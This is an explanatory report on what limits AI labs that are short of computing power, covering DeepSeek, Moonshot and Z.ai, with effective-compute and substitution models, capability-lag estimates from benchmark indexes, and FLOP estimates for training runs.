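# Which inputs hold back an AI lab that is short of computing power

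## What it means for an input to hold a lab back

An AI lab is a company or research group that builds large AI models. It needs computing power (compute), algorithms, training data and researchers, and some labs also train on text produced by a rival's model. Labs differ most in compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in its *Data Insights* series that the American lab Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and the infrastructure around it between July and September 2026. Two Chinese labs spent far less on research compute over twelve months ending in 2025: $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), according to calculations from the companies' stock-market filings in Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). In 2025, Anthropic outspent the two Chinese labs together by more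 than ten to one, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Money explains part of this gap, and US export rules, which have limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, explain another part. Yet the smaller labs are not ten times worse. DeepSeek believes it trails the leading US companies by 12 to 18 months with about a twentieth of their compute, according to leaked minutes of an investor meeting with its founder, Liang Wenfeng, which Zhang described in July 2026 in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company suspended its next funding round days after the remarks spread online, which suggests that the leak was real but doesn't confirm the wording.

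The input that holds a lab back, its binding input, is the one that would speed up its progress most if the lab had more of it and the same amount of everything else. A lab in DeepSeek's position is compute-constrained, meaning it has several times less compute than the leaders, but its binding input could be compute, data or people.

### Where the compute goes

Analysts measure compute in chips, chip-hours or FLOP (arithmetic operations). A lab divides its compute among experiments, the final training run and serving. Experiments come before the final run and include small trial models, tests of whether an idea still works at a larger scale, and runs that fail. The final run produces the model the lab releases. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model for users.

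Denain and Wu estimate that the final training run took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Most of the rest went to experiments, to generating training data and to models that the companies never released. The estimates have wide error bars, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its Hailuo models, but the final run was a minor expense at all three companies. OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on serving users in 2024, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. "Short of compute" can therefore mean at least three things: too little for final training runs, for other research and development, or for serving users. A lab may have enough for one use and far too little for another.

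### How a model gets trained

Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Each prediction error leads to small adjustments in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Post-training then teaches the model skills and how to behave.

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a current example. DeepSeek pre-trained the larger of its two V4 models, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens. For post-training, it built separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each specialist first learned from curated examples and then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted based on a score for each attempt. Finally, DeepSeek used distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, to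 teach a single model to do what the specialists do. The term also comes up in accusations of copying from rivals, but here the teachers were DeepSeek's own models.

Pre-training needs many chips and a lot of text, while post-training needs graded tasks and expert-written examples. Those take money and staff time even when chips are plentiful.

V4-Pro is also a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and routes each token through only a few of them. V4-Pro has 384 experts in each layer and uses six per token, plus one that all tokens share. It has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. The arithmetic per token depends mainly on the active parameters, while the memory needed to hold the model depends on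 the total. Estimating V4-Pro's training compute from its total parameter count would therefore give a figure about thirty times too high.

The number of active parameters doesn't directly measure a model's quality. V4-Flash, DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, has 13 billion active parameters, compared with 37 billion in the earlier V3.2. Yet its pre-trained version beat V3.2's on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek credits better architecture, cleaner data and improved training methods, so some input other than compute evidently improved.

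### Effective compute

The usual way to capture that other quantity is to ask how much compute an older recipe would have needed for the same result. In symbols,

$$E = A \times C$$

where $C$ is the compute that a lab spends on training, $A$ is its algorithmic efficiency and $E$ is its effective compute. Epoch AI pictures this as a curve of capability against compute that shifts to the left when methods improve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives made-up but handy numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*: if a $10 million run solves 40% of some set of coding tasks, an idea that doubles $A$ brings the same score for $5 million. He adds that labs seldom pocket the saving. They spend the $10 million anyway and get a better model.

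For a lab and a leader, the comparison is

$$\frac{E_{\text{lab}}}{E_{\text{leader}}} = \frac{A_{\text{lab}}}{A_{\text{leader}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{lab}}}{C_{\text{leader}}}$$

A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods has a tenth of the effective compute. To catch up, it would need methods ten times as efficient as the leader's. An idea that raises $A$ by the same factor at both labs leaves the ratio unchanged, so only efficiency gains that help the smaller lab more will narrow the gap.

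Two things complicate the formula. First, $A$ is a residual that includes everything that makes a given amount of compute go further, and Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Second, $A$ depends on $C$. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. The models had at most 29 million parameters, so applying this result to modern runs is an extrapolation, but it suggests that the same idea may be worth less to a small lab than to a rival with ten times the chips.

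(The phrase has a narrower use too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies "effective compute" to the research work that AI models can do on a lab's chips.)

### When one input can replace another

In $E = A \times C$, doubling $A$ has the same effect as doubling $C$, so the formula alone can't show which input holds a lab back. That depends on how hard each is to double, and $A$ comes from researchers running experiments, which also use compute.

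The key quantity here is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, a measure of how easily one input can stand in for another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a lab's research effort with a standard formula from economics. With equal weights on the two inputs it reads

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

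where $K$ is experiment compute and $L$ is researchers. Above $\sigma = 1$ the two are substitutes, below it they are complements, and at zero neither can replace the other at all.

Suppose that a leading lab has 10 units of each input, and that a compute-constrained lab has the same 10 units of researchers and 1 unit of compute. The leader's research output is 10 whatever the value of $\sigma$. The smaller lab's is not:

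| $\sigma$ | Output now | With compute doubled | With researchers doubled | Researchers needed to equal the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 28 units |
| 1 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 100 units |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 | no number is enough |
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | no number is enough |

At $\sigma = 0.5$, compute holds the lab back far more than researchers do, and output could not exceed 2 however many researchers the lab hired. At $\sigma = 2$, researchers hold it back more, even though the lab is short of compute and well staffed, because people can do much of the work that experiments would have done.

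Part of that flip occurs because doubling 10 units adds more than doubling 1. If the lab added a single unit instead, compute would help more at $\sigma = 2$ as well. Comparing equal proportional increases makes sense for inputs that have no common unit, but a lab with cash to spend will care about progress per dollar, and chips it cannot legally buy may have no useful price. In this example, doubling and adding a single unit both point to compute when the inputs are complements, but they can give different answers when the inputs are substitutes.

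Either case is plausible. A good researcher can design one small test that replaces ten large ones. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and only a large run will reveal the failure. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, from the same data on four labs, fall on opposite sides of 1.

### The goal changes the answer

Matching last year's best models is the goal that takes a lab the least compute. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls several-fold each year, by Epoch AI's reading of the published estimates, and the lab can copy known methods and train on a stronger model's outputs. Other shortages then start to matter. In an unofficial translation of the DeepSeek investor meeting, published by the newsletter The Low Down, Liang says that the gap in post-training lies mainly in high-quality annotation, meaning examples that skilled people write or label.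 He says that annotation takes time and that neither money nor chips would speed it up. A few answers earlier he had blamed the cost, but neither explanation points to a shortage of chips.

A lab cannot overtake its rivals by copying them, so to reach the frontier first it has to find better methods of its own, and it usually has to try them at scale. Liang put the largest current models at roughly 800 billion active parameters, against tens of billions for China's best, and said that DeepSeek could not afford to train one that size even if it spent all its new funding, more than $7 billion, on compute. He also said that exploratory research needs very few chips and mostly needs ideas. The two remarks are compatible if ideas limit the early stage of research and compute limits the later stage of proving them in a big model. Inventing a method costs much less than training the largest model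 with it. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* offers some support for Liang's view of exploratory research. It catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and concludes that caps on compute would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A shortage of chips most directly limits a lab's ability to serve many users. When DeepSeek launched V4 in April 2026, it priced the Pro version at up to twelve times the Flash version, citing "constraints in high-end compute capacity" (Geo News, 2026). DeepSeek expected Huawei's new Ascend chips to ease the shortage later in the year. But the South China Morning Post noted that leading Chinese models still depend on American chips for training, so a large delivery from Huawei could help with serving but do much less for the next training run.

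How much a shortage of serving capacity hurts DeepSeek depends on its goals. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked minutes, describes a company that puts the vast majority of its resources into pursuing the upper limits of machine intelligence and once considered closing its consumer products. The same shortage would hurt a lab that depends on subscription revenue far more.

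### Present level and next step

Much of the argument over DeepSeek has confused the question of why its models are as good as they are with the question of what limits the next one, and an answer to one can be a poor guide to the other.

An input can account for most of a lab's progress so far and have little left to add. For example, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute and three times the leader's efficiency has 0.3 of the leader's effective compute. Efficiency explains why it is at 0.3 and not 0.1. But if the threefold gain came from training on a rival's outputs, and the lab has already taken most of what this can give, the next doubling of effective compute has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from more compute.

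Chips that DeepSeek bought before the US export controls helped it reach its level, while the chips it could not buy limited where it went next. In early 2025, many commentators instead took its strong, cheaply produced models as proof that the controls had failed and that AI no longer needed huge numbers of advanced chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, separated the two claims in his testimony to Congress (*DeepSeek*, 2025). He found some merit in the first, since Nvidia had legally sold China slightly weakened chips until the US closed that gap in October 2023, but he called the second wrong. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) traced DeepSeek's efficiency in part to chips bought before the controls, including a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s, and pointed out that Liang, DeepSeek's founder, named the chip embargo as his main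 constraint.

Amodei made a similar argument at the time, but he had an interest in it, since his company competes with DeepSeek and he was campaigning for tighter controls. Liang's remarks need the same care, because he was speaking to investors, and a founder would rather tell investors that he lacks resources than that he lacks skill. According to the minutes, he attributed every difference from the US, in talent, models and applications, to compute. His claim is also about the gap between countries, which is a third question. A lab could be behind entirely because of years of scarce chips and still gain most this quarter from better annotated data.

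According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, but most of them arrived in the two months before the meeting, when V4 was already out or nearly out. V4 was therefore built with an older and smaller stock of chips, and dividing its capability by DeepSeek's current chip count would make the lab look less efficient than it was.

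## Measuring how far behind a lab is

To judge what a lab's compute, methods and data have achieved, an analyst first needs to compare its models with the leaders'. The usual measure is the capability lag, the number of months since the leading models were only as good as the lab's best model is now. The analyst scores the lab's best model on some scale and finds the last day on which the best leading model scored no higher. The lag is the time since that day.

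The Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. The model scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI created to combine many benchmark results into one number per model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on November 18, 2025, with 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. The lag grows by a day every day until Moonshot releases a better model, and by May 18 it had reached six months. A lag measured on release day is therefore a low point, and an average over many days is higher.

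### How the ECI works

No evaluator runs every benchmark on every model, and old benchmarks stop being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly. The ECI gets around this with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for comparing students who sat different exams. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k_b(\theta_m - \delta_b)}}$$

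where $\theta_m$ is the model's capability, $\delta_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $k_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. It can then compare a model that took only hard tests with one that took only easy tests, as long as other models took both. Two models fix the scale: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

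Epoch AI refits the index as results come in, which changes old scores, and small changes can greatly alter a measured lag. Its comparison of US and Chinese models counts two models as level if their scores are within one point of each other. In the scores used for that comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2 had 144.6 and OpenAI's o3 had 146.8. o3 had taken the lead in April 2025 and V3.2 came out on December 1, so the lag was seven and a half months. By May 2026, neither model had changed, but refitting had raised V3.2 to 146.5 and o3 to 147.3, less than a point apart. GPT-5 was the next leader with a clearly better score, so the same rule now gives V3.2 a lag of under four months at its release.

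The rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another matters as much. For its May 2026 estimate of how far open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) trail the best closed ones, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. This gave an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Requiring the open model's best-estimate score to be higher gave six months. The average gap in the same data was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. That suggests a lag of about eight months.

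### The published estimates

Several other groups have made estimates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing office, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 (CAISI 2026), and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. (The office has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).) Two estimates cover only cyber capabilities, meaning skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. They are *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of Epoch AI. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a company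 that tests models independently.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | data to December 2025 | best Chinese and best US models, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | open-weight models and the best models, average since 2023 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
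| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | about 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | about 6 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro against closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | about 3 |
| Leaked DeepSeek minutes | July 2026 | DeepSeek and the leading US companies | 12 to 18 |

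The estimates differ partly because they compare different things. Epoch AI's maximum gap of 14 months dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. That gap raises the average since 2023 but is weak evidence about 2026. The open-weight figures for the early years also include American models such as Meta's Llama, which helps explain why one estimate is three months and another is seven for roughly the same period.

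Most of the averages follow whichever lab in a group is ahead at the time. Any other lab in the group lags at least as much as the leader, and often more. An analyst who applies Raschka's three-month figure to DeepSeek is using Moonshot's lag.

The figure comes from unauthenticated minutes and has no published method. Liang Wenfeng may have meant the gap between released models, the gap between what the companies have internally, or the time DeepSeek would need to build something equivalent.

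### Saturated and public tests

We can't convert a gap in points into time unless we know how fast the leader gains points and how close both models are to the top of the scale. Stanford University's AI Index put the best US model only 2.7 points ahead of the best Chinese one, but some benchmarks give nearly the same score to models that are far apart on others. Here are five of the benchmarks in CAISI's July results, with scores in percent. GPT-5.5 came out one day before V4 Pro.

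| Benchmark | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | yes | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | yes | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | yes | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | yes | 32 (estimated) | 39.3 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | no | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 |

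The mathematics contest is saturated, since it has only 30 problems and all three models solve almost all of them. Small differences near the top can still reflect large differences in ability. Going from 97.1% to 99.5%, the score of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same contest, multiplies the odds of solving a problem by about six, while going from 73.6% to 81.0% on SWE-Bench Verified multiplies them by only 1.5. But with so few problems, one lucky answer moves the contest score by more than three points, so it can't be used to measure how far behind a lab is.

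Tuning to public benchmarks can also make a lab's lag look shorter than it is. A lab can raise its score by training on a benchmark, or on very similar questions, without improving as much at other work. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because the developers of open-weight models optimise harder for the public ones. It says its own lag estimates may therefore be too short. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones.

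DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same split. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI used a simpler version of the formula above, with $k_b$ fixed at 1 and individual tasks in place of whole benchmarks. On its scale, 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so the odds for GPT-5.5 were about fourteen times those for V4. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but fell well behind it on PortBench and on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning that CAISI ran on non-public tasks (46% for V4 against 63% for Opus 4.6).

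CAISI's figure is better than DeepSeek's in most respects. CAISI belongs to a government that restricts chip sales to China, so it has a stake in the result, but it fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that a faulty set-up wasn't lowering V4's scores. The weakness of its figure is that each of the five domains counts equally. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning test in the V4 results, so it carried as much weight as three mathematics contests together. Someone who cares little about abstract puzzles could reasonably estimate a lag shorter than eight months.

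CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, yet GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many of its challenges as GLM-5.2 did, so secrecy isn't the whole explanation either. Hard tests on which models still score below the maximum separate them even when the questions are public, perhaps because long tasks of this kind are harder to practise for.

The evidence on Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is narrower. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking and gives no lag in months. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. In 41 tasks that asked for a working exploit of a browser component, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average. K3's overall cyber score is based on those 41 tasks alone,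 so its error bars are wide. The results still put K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 and clearly behind the US leaders.

### Unreleased models

All of these figures depend on which models the leading companies have released. In January 2026 Tang Jie, co-founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, told a conference in Beijing that the gap "may in fact be widening" because US companies have many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). His remark is more credible because Z.ai had listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange that month, when a founder would normally want to promote his company.

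His argument contains two claims, and they need different evidence. Suppose that a leading company holds a finished model for $h_{\text{leader}}$ months before release and the lagging lab holds its own for $h_{\text{lab}}$ months. Then

$$L_{\text{internal}} = L_{\text{public}} + h_{\text{leader}} - h_{\text{lab}}$$

where $L$ is the lag. If US companies hold their models for four months and Z.ai holds its own for one, a public lag of six months hides an internal lag of nine. That supports the claim that benchmarks understate the gap. For the gap to be widening, though, either the public lag or the difference in holding times has to be growing. A constant delay only shifts the lag by a constant.

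The best public evidence for Tang's view arrived after he spoke. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations that defend software against attack (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). CAISI was able to test it. On ExploitBench, the exploit-writing benchmark that K3 also took, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% of the available points, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5, the best public model in the comparison, and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. An analyst limited to public models would have missed almost half of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the leader. But on PortBench Mythos Preview was only two points ahead of GPT-5.5, and on the hacking challenges it was behind, so leaving out unreleased models hardly changed the measured lag in those skills.

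The same episode is also evidence against Tang. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, from Tang's company, Z.ai, could build complete exploits by itself, which they say no model before Mythos Preview could do. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that weak safeguards are dangerous, so it had reason to stress GLM-5.3's abilities. Still, Z.ai released the model in August, and a lead that lasts a few months doesn't look like a widening one.

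The trend in public models is mixed. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four, and the gap rose from about 7 points to 8, but the 90% interval on the later gap is 7 to 11 points, so the change may be noise. On cyber, UK AISI found that the lag shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter analysis from August 2026, placed that model more or less at the frontier on agentic coding benchmarks, which test multi-step programming work. Those scores came from the release announcement, so the caution about public tests applies. *How far behind are open models?* gives Tang some support, because it found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has been wider since. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which relies on Artificial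 Analysis scores, found the opposite trend, with the lag peaking at nearly 10 months around December 2024 and then falling to between two and three and a half months. Tang is probably right that the published lags are too short, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether the gap has been growing.

### Choosing a figure

When an analyst converts the lag into a ratio of effective compute, an error of a few months can change the ratio a lot. The following steps keep that error visible, using Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026 as the example.

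1. Decide whose lag it is and against whom. Here it is Moonshot's best model against the best publicly available closed models. For DeepSeek, start again with DeepSeek's own best model.

2. Fix the date, and say whether the figure is a release-day lag or an average. Mixing the two can easily add or remove a couple of months.

3. Prefer a lag from hard or private tests that the lab did not choose. If there is only a figure from a mostly public index, correct it using models that have both. Applied to Artificial Analysis scores, the method of *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives a lag of 2.2 months for V4 Pro and 3.4 for GLM-5.2. CAISI's results imply about eight and six. The corrections are therefore roughly six months and two and a half, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks suggests about four. Adding two and a half to six months to Raschka's three puts K3.1 Pro between five and a half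 and nine months behind, with a middle value of about seven.

4. Take the uncertainty from the spread between methods. A confidence interval from a single index covers only the noise in its benchmark scores. It leaves out the choice of benchmarks, the rule for ties and any tuning by the lab, which together account for most of the disagreement.

5. Keep unreleased models as a separate term. There is too little evidence on holding times to estimate them well, and two or three extra months would be a guess. The term matters when the question is about research, where the leaders already work with their unreleased models. It matters much less to a customer choosing a product.

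K3.1 Pro is an estimated seven months behind the best public models, give or take two, and possibly further behind the leading companies' internal models. Liang's figure of 12 to 18 months for DeepSeek is outside that range. It could still be right if US companies hold their models back at least five months longer than DeepSeek does, if DeepSeek trails Moonshot by a similar amount, or if a combination of the two makes up the difference.

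## Working out the compute behind one training run

Once an analyst knows how far behind a lab is, the next step is to work out how much compute the lab used to get there. The final training run is a small part of that total, but it is the part outsiders can estimate best, because the estimate depends on a few numbers that labs with downloadable models often publish. The two standard methods are the token estimate, which multiplies the size of the model by the amount of text it processed, and the chip estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by how long and how fast they ran. These methods use different facts about the same run, so comparing them will often reveal an error in either one.

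### The token estimate

To train on one token, a model makes a forward pass, which produces its prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. In the forward pass, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. The backward pass needs two more rounds of the same size, one to trace the error back through the layers and one to find the adjustment for each parameter. That makes six operations per active parameter per token:

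$$C \approx 6 \times N \times T$$

where $C$ is the compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of active parameters and $T$ is the number of training tokens.

Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, treats the formula's result as an order-of-magnitude estimate and notes that it excludes attention (the step in which each token draws on earlier ones), the routing of tokens to experts and the traffic between chips. Attention is the most important of these omissions because the compute it needs per token usually grows with the length of text that the model handles at once.

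### The chip estimate

$$C \approx n \times t \times s \times u$$

Here $n$ is the number of chips, $t$ is the running time in seconds, $s$ is the top speed of one chip in FLOP per second and $u$ is the utilisation, the share of that speed used for the model's arithmetic. Utilisation is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Labs rarely publish it. For Huawei's Ascend chips, Cunningham assumes 30%, the figure Huawei reported for a carefully tuned run on about 6,000 of them.

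When a lab publishes both its token count and its chip-hours, an analyst can set the two estimates equal and solve for $u$. If the answer is around 30% or 40%, the published numbers are consistent. If it is 5% or 200%, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

### DeepSeek-V3 in full

DeepSeek published everything needed for this check in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The token estimate is

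$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. It listed the hours and priced them at $2 each, its assumption about the cost of renting an H800:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
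| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total comes to about $10^{10}$ chip-seconds. By Nvidia's specification, an H800 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at full speed the chips would have done $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Dividing the FLOP estimate from the token count by this gives a utilisation of 33%. Utilisation is 35% if we count only the pre-training hours, which is more exact because the 14.8 trillion tokens belong to that stage.

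Communication accounts for part of the unused speed. Sending tokens to experts on other machines takes about as long as the arithmetic, so DeepSeek wrote software that does both at once and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

The utilisation figure also depends on the number format. DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles a chip's speed compared with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is about 33% measured against the 16-bit speed and about 17% measured against the 8-bit speed. Either figure works if it is multiplied by the speed for the same format, but multiplying the 8-bit speed by 33% would double the estimate.

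People have argued a lot about the $5.576 million, partly over whether DeepSeek told the truth, a doubt that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions in passing. The check supports DeepSeek's figures. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, so DeepSeek could hardly have misstated the 37 billion. If it had used three times as many chip-hours on the same text, its chips would have run at 11% of their 16-bit speed, which is hard to believe of a team that put so much work into its training software. To hide a much larger run, DeepSeek would have had to understate the tokens and the hours in about the same proportion. That is possible, but it's simpler to believe the figures. They cover only the final run, though, as DeepSeek itself pointed out.

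Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B gives a second estimate of utilisation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that this dense model, which performed about as well as V3 or worse, took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H800s. Meta said it trained the model on over 15 trillion tokens, so the token estimate is about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and utilisation is again 33%. On both runs, one chip delivered about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per hour, a handy rate for converting between chip-hours and FLOP.

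Llama needed eleven times as many chip-hours as V3 and used eleven times as many parameters on each token (405 billion against 37 billion), so nearly all of V3's saving in chip-hours came from using fewer parameters per token. DeepSeek's engineering still mattered, because without it the slower links between H800 chips would probably have pushed DeepSeek's chip utilisation below Meta's.

Labs can run the calculation forwards when they plan a model. The Korean company SK Telecom had 1,024 Nvidia H200s for about 75 days to pre-train A.X K1, and chose the model's size to fit, according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so at 33% utilisation the chips provide about $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is enough to train a model with 33 billion active parameters on around 11 trillion tokens.

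### The base model under a reasoning model

DeepSeek's R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem at length in writing before it answers. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that training R1 cost $294,000, and many headlines gave that as the price of the whole model.

The figure covers 147,000 H800-hours at the same $2 an hour. About 101,000 of them went to R1-Zero, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. R1 itself took 41,000, and preparing examples for it took 5,000. All of this work started from V3, which DeepSeek had already pre-trained. Adding the $5.3 million for V3's pre-training brings the cost to about $5.6 million, nineteen times the headline figure.

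The 147,000 GPU-hours come to at most about $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or 5% of V3's total, so R1 and V3, the model it was built on, together took roughly $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates $4 \times 10^{24}$, which is close enough for any comparison with a rival.

The same mistake is possible with models that aren't sold as reasoning models. Moonshot pre-trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens (*Kimi K2 Technical Report*, 2025), then continued from K2 with about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images to make Kimi K2.5 (*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report*, 2026). Counting only the new tokens would miss about half the compute behind K2.5.

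V3 has a smaller problem of this kind. DeepSeek post-trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early R1-series model, and the 5,000 hours in the cost table leave out the work of making that teacher. An estimate of the compute needed to repeat V3 from scratch should include the teacher, but an analyst adding up all of DeepSeek's compute should count it once, under research.

### What DeepSeek and Moonshot disclosed for their newer models

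The table applies the token estimate to the models with published details. The last column converts the result into H800-hours at the rate from V3 and Llama, except for V3, whose hours DeepSeek reported.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens (trillions) | FLOP | H800-hours (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 2.8 |
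| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 | $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2.5, with K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | about 30.5 | $5.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 | $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | undisclosed (35 assumed) | $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ | 18.5 |

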